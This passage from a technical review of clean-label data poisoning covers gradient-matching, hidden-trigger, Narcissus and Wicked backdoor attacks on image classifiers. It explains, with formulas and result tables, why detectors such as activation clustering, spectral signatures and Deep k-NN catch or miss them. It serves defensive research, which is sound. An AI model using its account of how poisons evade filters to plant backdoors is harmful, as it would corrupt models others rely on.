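The attack also works when many of the poisons are removed. When the researchers randomly removed half of the victim's ImageNet data, poisons included, it still succeeded in all five runs, and with 70% removed it succeeded in three of five. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that 500 MetaPoison poisons drawn at random from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 crafted as a set. The poisons therefore can't depend on an exact set of other poisons being present. Many of them probably match the target's gradient in part by themselves, and a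 detector that compares gradients could look for that match.

### What the alignment proposition proves

Geiping and colleagues prove a proposition about when ordinary training on T will also reduce the adversarial loss A. It assumes that A can't fall without limit and that its gradient changes smoothly, at a rate of at most C. It also assumes that the victim trains by plain gradient descent, θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − αₖ∇T(θₖ). Let γₖ be the angle between ∇T and ∇A at step k. Then the step reduces A whenever

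αₖC < β cos γₖ ‖∇A(θₖ)‖ / ‖∇T(θₖ)‖

for some fixed β below 1. (The proposition as printed has the ratio of gradients upside down, but its proof uses the ratio given here.) If the cosine also stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onwards, the gradient of A shrinks to zero.

The proof uses the fact that a short enough step against one loss's gradient also lowers any other loss whose gradient is less than 90 degrees away. Suppose that in the two-weight example the clean images contribute a gradient of (−0.5, 2). Its first component has the opposite sign to the frog's gradient of (1, 0), so training on clean images alone would raise the adversarial loss and keep the frog classified as a frog. Adding the poisons' (2, 0) gives a total of (1.5, 2), whose cosine with the frog's gradient is 0.6, so a short enough training step now lowers the adversarial loss.

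The proposition concerns the gradient of the whole training set, but the attacker controls only the poisons' share of it. The attack also aligns gradients only at the weights of the fixed clean network, while the proposition requires alignment at nearly every step of a different network's training. Geiping and colleagues call this alignment throughout training their strongest assumption. If pixel changes were unlimited, the attacker could satisfy it by turning a poison into a copy of the frog, whose gradient would match at any weights, but a small ε does not guarantee such a match.

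The proposition also doesn't guarantee a successful attack. A gradient of zero means that the adversarial loss has levelled off, which could happen while the model still labels the frog correctly. The proposition also leaves out the random batches and momentum that real victims use in training.

The proposition explains why lasting alignment would be enough, but only experiments can show whether the alignment lasts. Geiping and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the adversarial gradient and the training gradient while a ResNet-18 trained. It stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but on clean data it started positive and then turned negative.

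### Success rates when the victim trains from scratch

To compare objectives fairly, Geiping and colleagues kept their own crafting procedure and replaced its cosine objective with either the feature-collision objective of *Poison Frogs!* or the centring objective of Bullseye Polytope. They ran MetaPoison with its original code. Each CIFAR-10 figure covers ten combinations of target and base class at a poison budget of 1%, with eight victim models trained for each combination.

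| Objective | ResNet-18, ε = 16 | Six-layer network, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 90% | 86.25% |
| MetaPoison (ε = 16 in both columns) | 42.5% | 35% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3.75% | 78.75% |
| Feature collision | 1.25% | 52.5% |

On ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded in 72 of 80 runs, while the two position-based objectives succeeded in three and one. The position-based objectives did much better on the six-layer network, with twice the perturbation budget, so training from scratch doesn't always defeat them.

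The 90% depends on a large ε and on the attacker knowing the victim's architecture. With ε = 8, poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against other ResNet-18s, 36% against MobileNet-V2 and 8% against VGG11. Making the poisons on two networks of each type raised the rate against VGG11 to 35%.

As with feature collision, success varies widely between targets. Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to attack 100 photographs of planes, trying each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 900 attacks. They trained eight victim models per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded against all eight models and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. Testing a detector on a few easy targets is therefore a different problem from testing it on hard ones.

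Gradient matching also scales to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With a budget of 0.05% and ε = 8, it succeeded against 80% of ResNet-18s trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues crafted the poisons in less than four GPU-hours with a public pretrained network, and they estimate that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 GPU-days.

All the poisons carry the same label, so even a budget of 0.05% can cover much of one class. As Huang and colleagues point out, one class makes up 0.1% of a balanced dataset with 1,000 classes. The attacker in the ImageNet test had therefore altered about half of the base class. A detector that examines one class at a time would be looking for a very large group.

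Gradient alignment has since become the usual way to attack models trained from scratch. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) calls it the current gold standard for clean-label poisoning, both for targeted attacks and for backdoor attacks, where it is used in an attack called Sleeper Agent.

### Can an outlier filter find these poisons?

Geiping and colleagues tested whether gradient-matching poisons stand out from their own class by measuring each image's distance from the base-class centroid in the victim's feature space. The poisons' distances were distributed much like those of clean images, and the poisons had not collided with the target.

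They then tried an outlier filter on CIFAR-10 with a 4% budget and ε = 16, and averaged the results over six attacks. A 4% budget is 2,000 poisons, or 40% of the 5,000 pictures in the base class. Removing 500 pictures from that class at random would therefore catch 200 poisons on average, and removing 1,000 would catch 400.

| | 500 pictures removed | 1,000 pictures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons removed by the filter | 248 | 467 |
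| Clean pictures removed by the filter | 252 | 533 |
| Poisons removed at random | 200 | 400 |
| Recall of the filter | 12.4% | 23.4% |
| Poisons left after filtering | 1,752 | 1,533 |

Geiping and colleagues describe the filter as only marginally better than guessing, which is a fair description of it as a defence. Even after the larger removal, 1,533 poisons remain, about 3% of the training set, and a budget of 1% was enough for a 90% success rate. The researchers did not report whether the attack still worked after filtering, but there is little reason to expect it to fail.

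Poisons were still somewhat more common among the outliers than in the class as a whole. A random draw of 500 pictures would usually contain within about 20 of the expected 200 poisons, so 248 is well outside what chance would produce. Distance from the class centre therefore gives some information about which pictures are poisoned, but far too little to clean a dataset.

The size of the attack may have made the poisons harder to filter out, because so many poisons shift the class centroid a long way. Suppose the average poison lies 10 units from the average clean picture. If poisons make up 40% of the class, the centroid is 4 units from the clean average and 6 from the poison average, so the two groups are almost equally far from it. With a 1% budget, poisons make up 10% of the class, and the distances are 1 and 9. The test did not include budgets that small, so it doesn't show how the filter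 would perform against them.

It also used features from the victim's poisoned network, not a clean one, and measured distance from only one centroid. It would therefore miss a poison that lies at an ordinary distance from the centre of the ships but whose neighbours are mostly frogs. Geiping and colleagues cite a nearest-neighbour check among the defences they expect to fail, but their table has no results for it. The table also leaves out gradient-based selection, as in EPIC, and the characteristic vectors that De Gaspari and colleagues use to summarise activations at several layers.

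*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can detect such an attack, but it requires an earlier, clean version of the dataset for comparison. For a given test picture, the method finds which labels each version makes plausible and raises an alarm if the two sets of labels don't overlap. Against *Witches' Brew* poisons that succeeded 35% of the time, it missed 9% of cases and gave false alarms in 3%. An alarm doesn't identify which training pictures to remove.

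## Why do detectors built for mislabelled backdoors miss correctly labelled ones?

Detectors designed for backdoors look for a group of pictures inside a class that all differ from the rest in the same way, which is a more specific sign than distance from the centre of the class. Two such detectors from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, still appear as baselines in new studies. Their designers developed both against mislabelled poisons, and the false labels are a large part of what makes those poisons detectable.

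### What activation clustering and spectral signatures assume

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a network can give two pictures the same label for different reasons. In one test, the poisons are stop signs with a sticky note on them, labelled as speed-limit signs. An ordinary speed-limit sign gets its label from its own features, but only the note ties a stop sign to that label, and this difference should appear in the activations. The defender therefore trains a network on the suspect data and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each class separately, the defender compresses the activations to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.

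K-means produces two clusters even when a class contains no poisons, so the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them is poisoned. The defender can compare their sizes, since in the tests by Chen and colleagues, clean classes split roughly in half, while poisons formed a smaller cluster of their own. The defender can also calculate a silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the points. A third check is to retrain the network without one of the clusters and then use it to classify the pictures left out. The retrained network classifies mislabelled stop signs as stop signs, which exposes the false label. This check is poorly suited to clean-label poisons, because the network will usually classify a poisoned ship as a ship, which matches its correct label. Chen and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, and mislabelled the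 poisons in all three.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduces the spectral signatures method, which assumes that the poisons in a class are displaced far enough that the class varies most in their direction. For each class, the defender subtracts the average position, finds the direction of greatest variation, and scores each picture by its squared distance from the average along that direction. The defender then deletes the highest-scoring pictures, removing 1.5 times the maximum expected number of poisons, and retrains. Tran and colleagues expect a large displacement because the poisons are mislabelled. If a picture of a plane is labelled "bird" and has a small mark in the corner, the mark is the only useful evidence for the label, so training amplifies the network's response to it.

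That reasoning held up well on mislabelled poisons. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 of them to one CIFAR-10 class, and one round of deletion usually left fewer than ten. After retraining, the trigger worked about as rarely as on a network trained without poisons. The method still worked when they merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class, which made the clean pictures more varied. It failed on raw pixels, where training had not amplified any signal.

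A defender looking for backdoors therefore needs the examples' positions in the representation space of a network trained on the poisons, but a clean network is better for finding feature collisions.

### How large does the shift have to be?

Suppose a fraction p of the pictures in a class are poisons, and the poisons' average position differs from the clean pictures' average position by a vector Δ. The class average then lies p‖Δ‖ from the clean average and (1 − p)‖Δ‖ from the poison average.

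The covariance matrix records how much the positions vary in every direction. It averages (z − m)(z − m)ᵀ over all the pictures, where z is a picture's position and m is the class average. The gap between the two groups contributes

(1 − p) · p²ΔΔᵀ + p · (1 − p)²ΔΔᵀ = p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ

The full covariance is this term plus the ordinary spread within each group:

Σ = (1 − p)Σ_clean + pΣ_poison + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ

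The poisons' displacement therefore adds p(1 − p)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ and nothing in perpendicular directions. Ships already vary in type, angle and background, so the added variance is detectable only when it exceeds this natural variance. Three cases show how strongly this depends on p and Δ. In each, the natural variance is set to 1, so distances are in standard deviations.

| Share of the class poisoned | Shift | Added variance | Compared with a natural variance of 1 |
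|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 0.10 × 0.90 × 36 = 3.24 | Visible |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.10 × 0.90 × 2.25 = 0.20 | Hidden |
| 1% | 6 | 0.01 × 0.99 × 36 = 0.36 | Hidden |

The added variance equals the natural variance when the shift is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 3.3 for a 10% share and 10 for a 1% share.

This is a rule of thumb. If a class varied by the same amount in every direction, even a small addition would make one direction stand out, given enough pictures. Real classes vary much more in some directions than in others, so a small addition is easily lost. Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates nearly all the poisons if ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/p, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. With σ² = 1, this stricter condition requires a shift of 7.7 for a 10% share and 24.5 for a 1% share. The visible case in the table does not meet it, but Tran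 and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant that would work in place of 6.

Their measurements show the predicted stretching. Adding mislabelled planes to the birds raised the largest singular value, which measures variation along the leading direction, by 35%, but raised the next largest by only 8%. Mislabelled cars among the cats raised the same two values by 85% and 16%.

Detection fails for different reasons in the two hidden cases in the table. With a shift of 1.5, the poisons and clean pictures overlap so much that a defender couldn't separate them even knowing the exact direction. With a 1% share and a shift of 6, the poisons lie almost six standard deviations from the average and would be easy to find along the right direction, but there are too few of them to make it the leading direction. The detector instead ranks the pictures by some natural difference, such as the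 background.

A better search can help only when the poisons are few but far from the clean pictures. SPECTRE, a later refinement of spectral signatures, is meant to provide one. According to Han and colleagues, it estimates the mean and covariance of each class in a way that a few outliers can't distort much, then rescales the space to amplify the directions in which the poisons differ from the clean pictures.

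Poisons can also be hard to detect when they shift in different directions. Suppose 10% of a class is poisoned and every poison is shifted by 6, but the shifts are divided equally among 50 perpendicular directions, with half of each group going one way and half the other. The average shift is then zero, and the variance along each direction grows by only 0.10 × 36 / 50 = 0.07. Triggerless poisons can behave like this because gradient matching does not require the pictures to move together in feature space. Poisons that all collide with the same frog do move together, at least in the network the attacker used to make them.

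Backdoor poisons usually shift representations in a common direction because they share a trigger, but for a clean-label backdoor, the size of the shift matters more. A ship with a patch in the corner still looks like a ship, so the network can fit its label without using the patch, and training puts little pressure on the network to amplify it.

### Why a clean-label attacker can't just add a trigger

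A trigger that the network ignores is hard to detect but useless to the attacker. When Turner and colleagues put an ordinary patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack barely worked. Even when they poisoned a quarter of a class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of the label directly. With 25 poisons, a patch trigger succeeded 88% of the time when the labels were false and 2.6% of the time when they were correct. With correct labels, the ordinary triggers tested had to be added to about 70% of a class's pictures to succeed more than 90% of the time. By then the model's accuracy on clean pictures of that class had fallen from 94% to about 85%, which could alert the victim.

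A clean-label attacker therefore has to make the network depend on the trigger without using a false label. The main attacks do this in different ways, so they may not all leave the same trace.

### Making the original picture harder to recognise

The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues weakens the competition. Before adding the trigger, the attacker alters each ship so that an independently trained network has trouble recognising it:

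x_adv = the x′ within a small distance of x that maximises L(x′, y)

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label and L is the loss of the independent network. A person still sees a ship in these pictures, but the usual evidence for "ship" is unreliable for the victim's network, which makes the trigger easier to learn.

With a fully visible trigger and no data augmentation, 75 poisons, or 1.5% of a class, were enough for the attack to succeed more than 50% of the time for half the classes. Turner and colleagues then made the trigger fainter and repeated it in all four corners so that random crops and flips would not remove it. This version needed at least 300 poisons. It worked best with the faint trigger in the training pictures and a fully visible one at test time.

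Turner and colleagues also used an image generator to blend each picture with one from another class. That attack was weaker, perhaps because the blended pictures were blurry. A network can learn to use the trigger when a picture has few other clear features, yet fail to use it in a sharp photograph that clearly shows an object from another class. Adversarial changes leave misleading features in the picture, so the network has to learn to rely on the trigger even when other features indicate a different class.

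Measurements of the loss support this account. With the trigger in place, the loss on the poisons was about as low as on clean pictures, and often lower. Without the trigger, the loss on the same pictures stayed high throughout training, so the network was relying heavily on the trigger to classify them correctly. Activation clustering assumes that the network gives poisons and clean pictures the same label for different reasons, and this can happen even when the poisons are correctly labelled. An attack that forces the network to depend on the trigger may even recreate the large shift that false labels produce.

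Turner and colleagues tested their poisons only with the loss-based filter that had exposed mislabelled ones, not with a clustering or spectral detector. They found no clearly mislabelled pictures among the 20 poisons the filter ranked highest.

### Leaving the trigger out of the training data

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, extend feature collision to a whole class of targets. Suppose the attacker wants planes with a patch on them to be classified as dogs. The attacker alters correctly labelled pictures of dogs so that they lie close to patched planes in feature space:

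minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² while keeping every pixel of z within ε of the original dog picture

Here z is the poison and s̃ is a plane with the patch pasted on. The patch never appears in the training data. To make the attack work on new planes and with the patch in any position, the algorithm draws a new set of randomly patched planes at every step, pairs each poison with a nearby one, and moves the poison slightly closer to it.

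The attack was tested on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, with 100 poisons added to 800 clean pictures of the base class. The victim trained only the last layer of a pretrained network to tell the two classes apart. The poisons reduced accuracy on patched pictures from 99% to 44%. The same number of mislabelled, visibly patched poisons reduced it to 42%. Like other collision attacks, this one depends on a stable feature space. In a version that used an earlier layer's features, accuracy on patched pictures was 50% when the victim trained one layer and 65% when the victim trained three.

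Saha and colleagues then tried spectral signatures and made the test easier for the defender by revealing which class contained the poisons. The detector deleted 135 of the 900 pictures in that class. In eight of the ten pairs, it caught none of the 100 poisons. In the other two, it caught 55 and 8.

Deleting 135 pictures at random would have caught about 15 poisons, so finding none in eight pairs is much worse than guessing. The poisons must have been less extreme than many clean pictures along the direction the detector used. They made up 11% of the class, so a shortage of poisons is not a good explanation. Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of separation between poisoned and clean pictures in the base class. The poisons may still have left a trace, because the attack moves them towards pictures of another class. A detector that compares them with that class might find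 them, but spectral signatures look at one class at a time.

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) replaces the collision with gradient matching, which lets a hidden trigger work on networks trained from scratch. The attacker matches the poisons' gradient to the average gradient of many patched plane images labelled "dog", instead of to the gradient of a single target. The attacker also chooses the dog images with the largest gradients to poison, and periodically retrains the substitute network on the poisoned data so that the poisons suit a network that has already learned from them. With 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and ε = 16, these two additions raised the success rate from 34% to 85%.

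Souri and colleagues compared several attacks under the same limits. Sleeper Agent succeeded 79% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, compared with 3.5% for the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues and 2.8% for the label-consistent attack. The comparison put the label-consistent attack at a disadvantage, because its trigger had to be made much fainter to stay within the limit.

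Both of the older detectors had some effect on Sleeper Agent:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 92% |
| Spectral signatures | 37% | 90% |
| Activation clustering | 15% | 72% |

Spectral signatures did better here than they would have if detectors always missed clean-label poisons. Souri and colleagues don't report how many poisons the detector removed, but their tests with fewer poisons allow a rough estimate. Attacks succeeded 72% of the time with 250 poisons, 50% with 100, and 25% with 50. A drop to 37% is therefore consistent with the detector removing more than 400 of the 500 poisons, although it could have achieved the same drop by removing fewer if they were the most influential ones.

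One possible reason is that the attacker chose dogs with unusually large gradients. These pictures are hard for the network to classify, so they may have been outliers before the attacker altered them. Activation clustering reduced the success rate further, but accuracy fell by 20 points, which suggests that it also deleted many clean pictures. A defence that reduces accuracy that much isn't very useful, and a success rate of 37% is still a serious backdoor.

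### Choosing a better trigger or better pictures

The attacks so far start with an arbitrary trigger and then work to connect it to a label. Narcissus, the attack of Zeng and colleagues, designs the trigger to suit the label from the start. The attacker looks for one pattern δ that makes pictures of the base class look even more typical of that class:

δ = the pattern within ε that minimises Σ L(f(x + δ), b)

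The sum runs over pictures x of the base class, b is their label, and f is a substitute network. The attacker trains the substitute on unrelated public pictures and then briefly on the base class, so the attack requires no pictures from the victim's other classes. If the base class is birds, the result is a faint pattern over the whole picture that pushes the network strongly towards the label "bird". The attacker adds this pattern to a few training pictures of birds and later, at three times the strength, to any picture they want the model to classify as a bird. With 25 poisons, or 0.5% of the class, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on CIFAR-10.

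Zeng and colleagues describe the trigger as pointing towards the inside of the class. They suggest that it activates many of the same neurons as genuine birds, which would explain why pruning suspicious neurons did not remove the backdoor. Their suggestion also seems to imply that the poisons would blend in with their class. This fits one of their tests, in which anti-backdoor learning, a defence that sets aside the pictures a network learns fastest, isolated 500 pictures and caught none of the 25 poisons. With 250 poisons, it caught three. They do not test activation clustering or spectral signatures.

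*Wicked Oddities* (2024) focuses on choosing which pictures to poison rather than on changing the trigger. Han and colleagues reason that some pictures contribute much more to a backdoor than others, so an attacker who chooses well can use an ordinary trigger. Earlier work had selected pictures by their loss, the size of their gradients, or how often the network learned and then forgot them during training. The method works with any trigger. Han and colleagues tested it with a small patch (Wicked-BadNets), a second image blended into the picture (Wicked-Blended) and a faint pattern of stripes (Wicked-SIG).

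### The same detector against four clean-label backdoors

In 2026, Han and colleagues tested several detectors against Narcissus and the three Wicked attacks. Each attack altered 500 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, 10% of one class, and the victim trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with the same settings each time. The table shows the attack success rate after filtering, with clean accuracy in brackets, both averaged over ten runs.

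| Defence | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% (95%) | 90% (95%) | 94% (95%) | 94% (95%) |
| Activation clustering | 4% (90%) | 89% (95%) | 94% (94%) | 94% (94%) |
| SPECTRE | 12% (90%) | 90% (94%) | 56% (94%) | 76% (94%) |
| Confusion Training | 10% (91%) | 81% (95%) | 57% (94%) | 76% (95%) |
| FLARE | 5% (54%) | 7% (55%) | 10% (46%) | 7% (49%) |
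| SAGE | 13% (93%) | 27% (95%) | 46% (95%) | 34% (94%) |

Confusion Training adds clean pictures with wrong labels to the training set, so that the network learns the real classes poorly but still learns the trigger. SAGE, Han and colleagues' own detector, has an advantage over the others because it starts with a few pictures already identified as clean or poisoned.

Activation clustering nearly eliminated Narcissus but had no useful effect on any of the Wicked attacks. All four attacks use correct labels and the same number of poisons, so neither factor can explain the difference. In the covariance formula, p is fixed at 10%, so only the size of the shift relative to the natural variance could explain it.

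The Narcissus trigger could plausibly produce a large shift. The attacker optimises it to have a strong effect on the network and adds the same pattern to all 500 poisons, so they should all move the same way. They move further into their own class rather than towards another one, but this makes no difference to the formula. A group of pictures that look too much like birds can stretch the bird class as much as a group that look like planes. Zeng and colleagues may therefore be right that the trigger resembles the class's own features, but wrong if they take this to mean that the poisons are hard to separate from the class.

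The Wicked attacks add ordinary triggers to pictures chosen for their influence. If those pictures were already unusual in different ways, they would be spread widely through the class, and the modest shift they share from the trigger would be hard to see. This is a guess, since Han and colleagues report success rates but not where the poisons lie in representation space. A direct test would compare the same trigger on selected and randomly chosen pictures, with enough random ones to make both attacks equally successful.

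SPECTRE's results fit the distinction between a small shift and an overlooked direction. Against Wicked-Blended, SPECTRE reduced the attack success rate to 56%, while activation clustering left it at 94%. This suggests that the blended poisons shared a direction that a better search could find. SPECTRE made no difference to Wicked-BadNets, whose poisons may overlap with the clean pictures. Abbasi and colleagues call spectral and activation filters effective against many mislabelled and patch-style poisons, but Wicked-BadNets uses a patch and evaded both kinds of filter.

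The success against Narcissus also needs a large qualification, because Han and colleagues used 500 poisons, 20 times as many as Zeng and colleagues needed. With 25 poisons in a class of 5,000, p(1 − p) is about 0.005 instead of 0.09, so the same shift adds only one eighteenth as much variance. The shift would have to exceed 14 standard deviations to match the natural variance, compared with 3.3 for 500 poisons. Activation clustering would also have trouble, because k-means tends to divide a large class along its main natural differences before it isolates a group of 25. An attacker who knew about these detectors could use fewer poisons. The 4% success rate shows that correct labels alone don't hide a backdoor, but it is little evidence of how well the detectors would work against the 25-poison attack.

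### When false labels don't give the poisons away

Mislabelled poisons can be hard to separate too. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clean and poisoned pictures overlap in feature space when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10. In Tran and colleagues' results, the detector did worst against the weakest backdoor. With 250 poisons, that backdoor worked 74% of the time and 57 poisons survived the filter. Raising the number to 500 made the backdoor work 90% of the time but also made the poisons easier to detect, and only seven survived.

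In *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that backdoored models commonly map poisoned and clean pictures with the same label to similar regions of activation space, even when the pictures are very different. Training encourages this because the last layers have to give both groups the same output. The researchers therefore use gradients with respect to the activations to separate the two groups.

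A false label makes a large shift more likely because it forces the network to use the trigger, but an attacker can force the network to use it in other ways. It would help the defender more to know how many poisons there are, how far they have moved and whether they moved together, but the defender doesn't know this in advance, and few attack papers report it.

### Can a detector suppress all four attacks?

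FLARE is the only detector in the comparison that reduced every attack's success rate to 10% or less. It looks for abnormal activations in all the hidden layers, not just the last, splits the training set into two clusters, and treats the more stable cluster as poisoned. But models trained on the remaining data had a clean accuracy of only 46% to 55%, compared with about 95% without a defence. Han and colleagues attribute the loss to the amount of training data that FLARE discards.

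The low attack success rates after FLARE are also weak evidence that it identifies these poisons. If a model with 50% accuracy spread its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would give the base label to about 5.6% of pictures from other classes even without a backdoor. The rates after FLARE are 5% to 10%, close to that figure, so the backdoor may be almost gone. But deleting most of the training set at random might have the same effect. A convincing test would need to report how many poisons FLARE removed and compare the result with deleting the same number of training pictures at random.

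## Can a poison's nearest neighbours give it away?

Activation clustering and spectral signatures examine each class separately, so they find a poisoned ship image only if it stands out from other ships. But a feature-collision poison labelled as a ship lies among frogs in representation space. Deep k-NN, Peri and colleagues' detector, looks for such poisons by comparing each training image with its nearest neighbours from every class. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2019) first described the method in *Strong Baseline Defenses Against Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks*, an early version of Peri and colleagues' paper. Abbasi and colleagues call Deep k-NN a practical and influential approach to detecting clean-label poisons.

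### How the vote works

The defender chooses a number k and then takes four steps:

1. Pass every training image through a feature extractor and record its position in feature space.
2. For each image, find the k other images closest to it in straight-line distance.
3. Count the labels of those k neighbours.
4. Keep the image if its own label is the most common or tied for most common. Otherwise, delete it.

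The defender trains the final model on whatever remains. Papernot and McDaniel had already used nearest neighbours in feature space to judge a network's predictions at test time. Deep k-NN instead checks the labels people gave the training images, so it can remove poisons before the final model learns from them.

Suppose five poisoned ship images lie in the middle of the frog images, closer to one another than to any frog. Each poison's four nearest neighbours are then the other four poisons, all labelled "ship", and every neighbour after that is a frog.

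| k | Neighbours labelled "ship" | Neighbours labelled "frog" | Result for the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | Kept |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | Kept, because of the tie |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | Deleted |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | Deleted |

With n poisons, each one has at most n − 1 fellow poisons among its neighbours. If the remaining k − (n − 1) neighbours are all frogs, the frogs win when

k − (n − 1) > n − 1, which means k > 2n − 2.

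The usual rule, k > 2n, is slightly stricter. It also works when the software counts each image as its own nearest neighbour, which gives every poison one extra vote.

The rule assumes that all the other neighbours share one label. With k = 11, a poison might have four other poisons labelled "ship", three frogs, two birds and two deer around it, and "ship" would win with four of the eleven votes. Gupta and colleagues mention this possibility but did not find it a problem in their experiments.

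A defender doesn't know n, so a large k is the safe choice. The search can take too much computation, because a dataset of 50,000 images has about 1.25 billion pairs to compare. Gupta and colleagues suggest using a sample of the images or a faster search algorithm.

### Tests that look only at the labelled class

Gupta and colleagues compared the vote with three simpler ways of deleting images. The first, the centroid test, deletes a fixed share of each class, starting with the images farthest from the class average.

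This test comes from research on attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied a version that discards every point outside a set radius of its class centre, combined with a second check along the line between the two class centres. When the defender knew the true centres, none of their attacks raised test error above 4% on two image datasets, even with 30% poisoned data. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack with 30% poisoned data raised the error to 40% on the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, though that dataset was still safe with 5% poisoned data.

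Those attackers could place points almost anywhere and choose the labels, so the error rates don't carry over to clean-label poisons. But a centre computed from poisoned data has the same weakness in both cases.

The second alternative, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), learns a boundary around most of the images in each class. The version in these experiments measures the similarity of two positions a and b as exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), where γ is a positive constant. The similarity is 1 when the positions coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Each image's score is the weighted sum of its similarities to other images in its class, and the detector flags images with low scores. Gupta and colleagues set it to treat about 1% of each class as outliers. Because nearby images raise each other's scores, a tight group of poisons could make its own members look normal.

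The third alternative deletes images at random. It serves as a control, since an attack might fail only because the defender happened to delete a few of its poisons.

The centroid test and the SVM measure how unusual a ship is among ships, whereas the vote measures whether the images around it have a different label. Suppose the ships are centred on (0, 0) and the frogs on (10, 0). A poison lies among the frogs at (9, 0), and an unusual but genuine ship lies at (0, 12). A centroid test that deletes one ship will delete the genuine one, because it is 12 units from the centre and the poison is only 9. A vote would probably delete the poison and keep the genuine ship, since the ships are still the closest class to it.

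### The feature-collision experiment

Gupta and colleagues repeated the watermarked attack of Shafahi and colleagues, in which every layer is trained. They ran 16 attacks with 50 poisons each, for a total of 800 poisons.

| Method | Poisons deleted | Clean images deleted | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN, k = 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 0% | 74.6% |
| Centroid distance | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% | 74.6% |
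| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| Random deletion | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 87.5% | 74.5% |

Deep k-NN missed only one poison and stopped every attack. For each attack, it also deleted about 300 clean images (0.6% of almost 50,000), far more than the 50 poisons. Losing those clean images made no visible difference to accuracy.

The centroid test detected poisons better than its success rate suggests. It deleted 50 images (1%) from each class, and the base class contained 50 poisons. On average, about 25 of the images deleted from the base class were poisons, whereas a random draw of 50 would usually contain one or none. Distance from the class centre was therefore very informative, unlike in the gradient-matching test of Geiping and colleagues, where it was only slightly better than guessing. But the remaining poisons, about 25 on average, were enough for half of the attacks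 to succeed.

The size of k made little difference to accuracy. With k = 3, Deep k-NN deleted 0.004% of the clean images (about two), and with k = 10,000 it deleted 1.3% (about 650).

### The Convex Polytope experiment

The second experiment repeated Zhu and colleagues' test with five poisoned ships, 500 training images and eight victim networks. Two of the networks, DenseNet121 and ResNet18, had architectures the attacker had not used to make the poisons. The 510 poisons came from 102 successful attacks, with five poisons in each.

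| Method | Poisons deleted | Clean images deleted | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN, k = 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 0% | 93.9% |
| Centroid distance | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 93.4% |
| One-class SVM | 114 of 510 | 7.1% | 70.1% | 91.7% |
| Random deletion | 47 of 510 | 10.0% | 66.8% | 91.3% |

Here the centroid test was almost as good as the vote at finding poisons. The five ships farthest from the centre of their class were nearly always the five poisons. But the test removed more clean images, because the defender doesn't know which class contains the poisons and has to delete the same share of all ten classes. Deleting five images per class removes 50, at least 45 of which are clean.

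The centroid test also had an advantage because its 10% removal rate exactly matched the share of ships that the attacker had altered. A defender who guessed 4% would have left at least three poisons in place, and one who guessed 20% would have deleted 100 images.

The feature-collision experiment had the same advantage, but the centroid test missed half the poisons there, so something else must explain the difference, possibly the quality of the features. The network was only about 75% accurate and each class had 5,000 images, so many genuine images were probably far from their class centre. The networks in the Convex Polytope experiment were more than 90% accurate, and each class had only 50 images.

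Random deletion reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 66.8%, although it caught only 9% of the poisons. If a defender deletes a tenth of the images at random, the chance that all five poisons remain is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The attack success rate was not much higher than that, which suggests losing one poison was usually enough to stop the attack. The one-class SVM did no better than random deletion at stopping attacks, even though it caught more than twice as many poisons.

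Plots of one network's feature space give some idea of which clean images the vote deletes. The vote deleted some frogs at the edge of the frog class but no clean ships. The deleted images did not look unusual to a person, so a defender would have trouble picking out the clean ones by eye.

Gupta and colleagues also tried to prevent the collision instead of detecting it, by using adversarial training on the feature extractor. The poisons then didn't get close to the target or surround it, and the attack failed. But accuracy fell to 79.8%, compared with more than 92% for the same type of network under the other defences.

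### How far these two results reach

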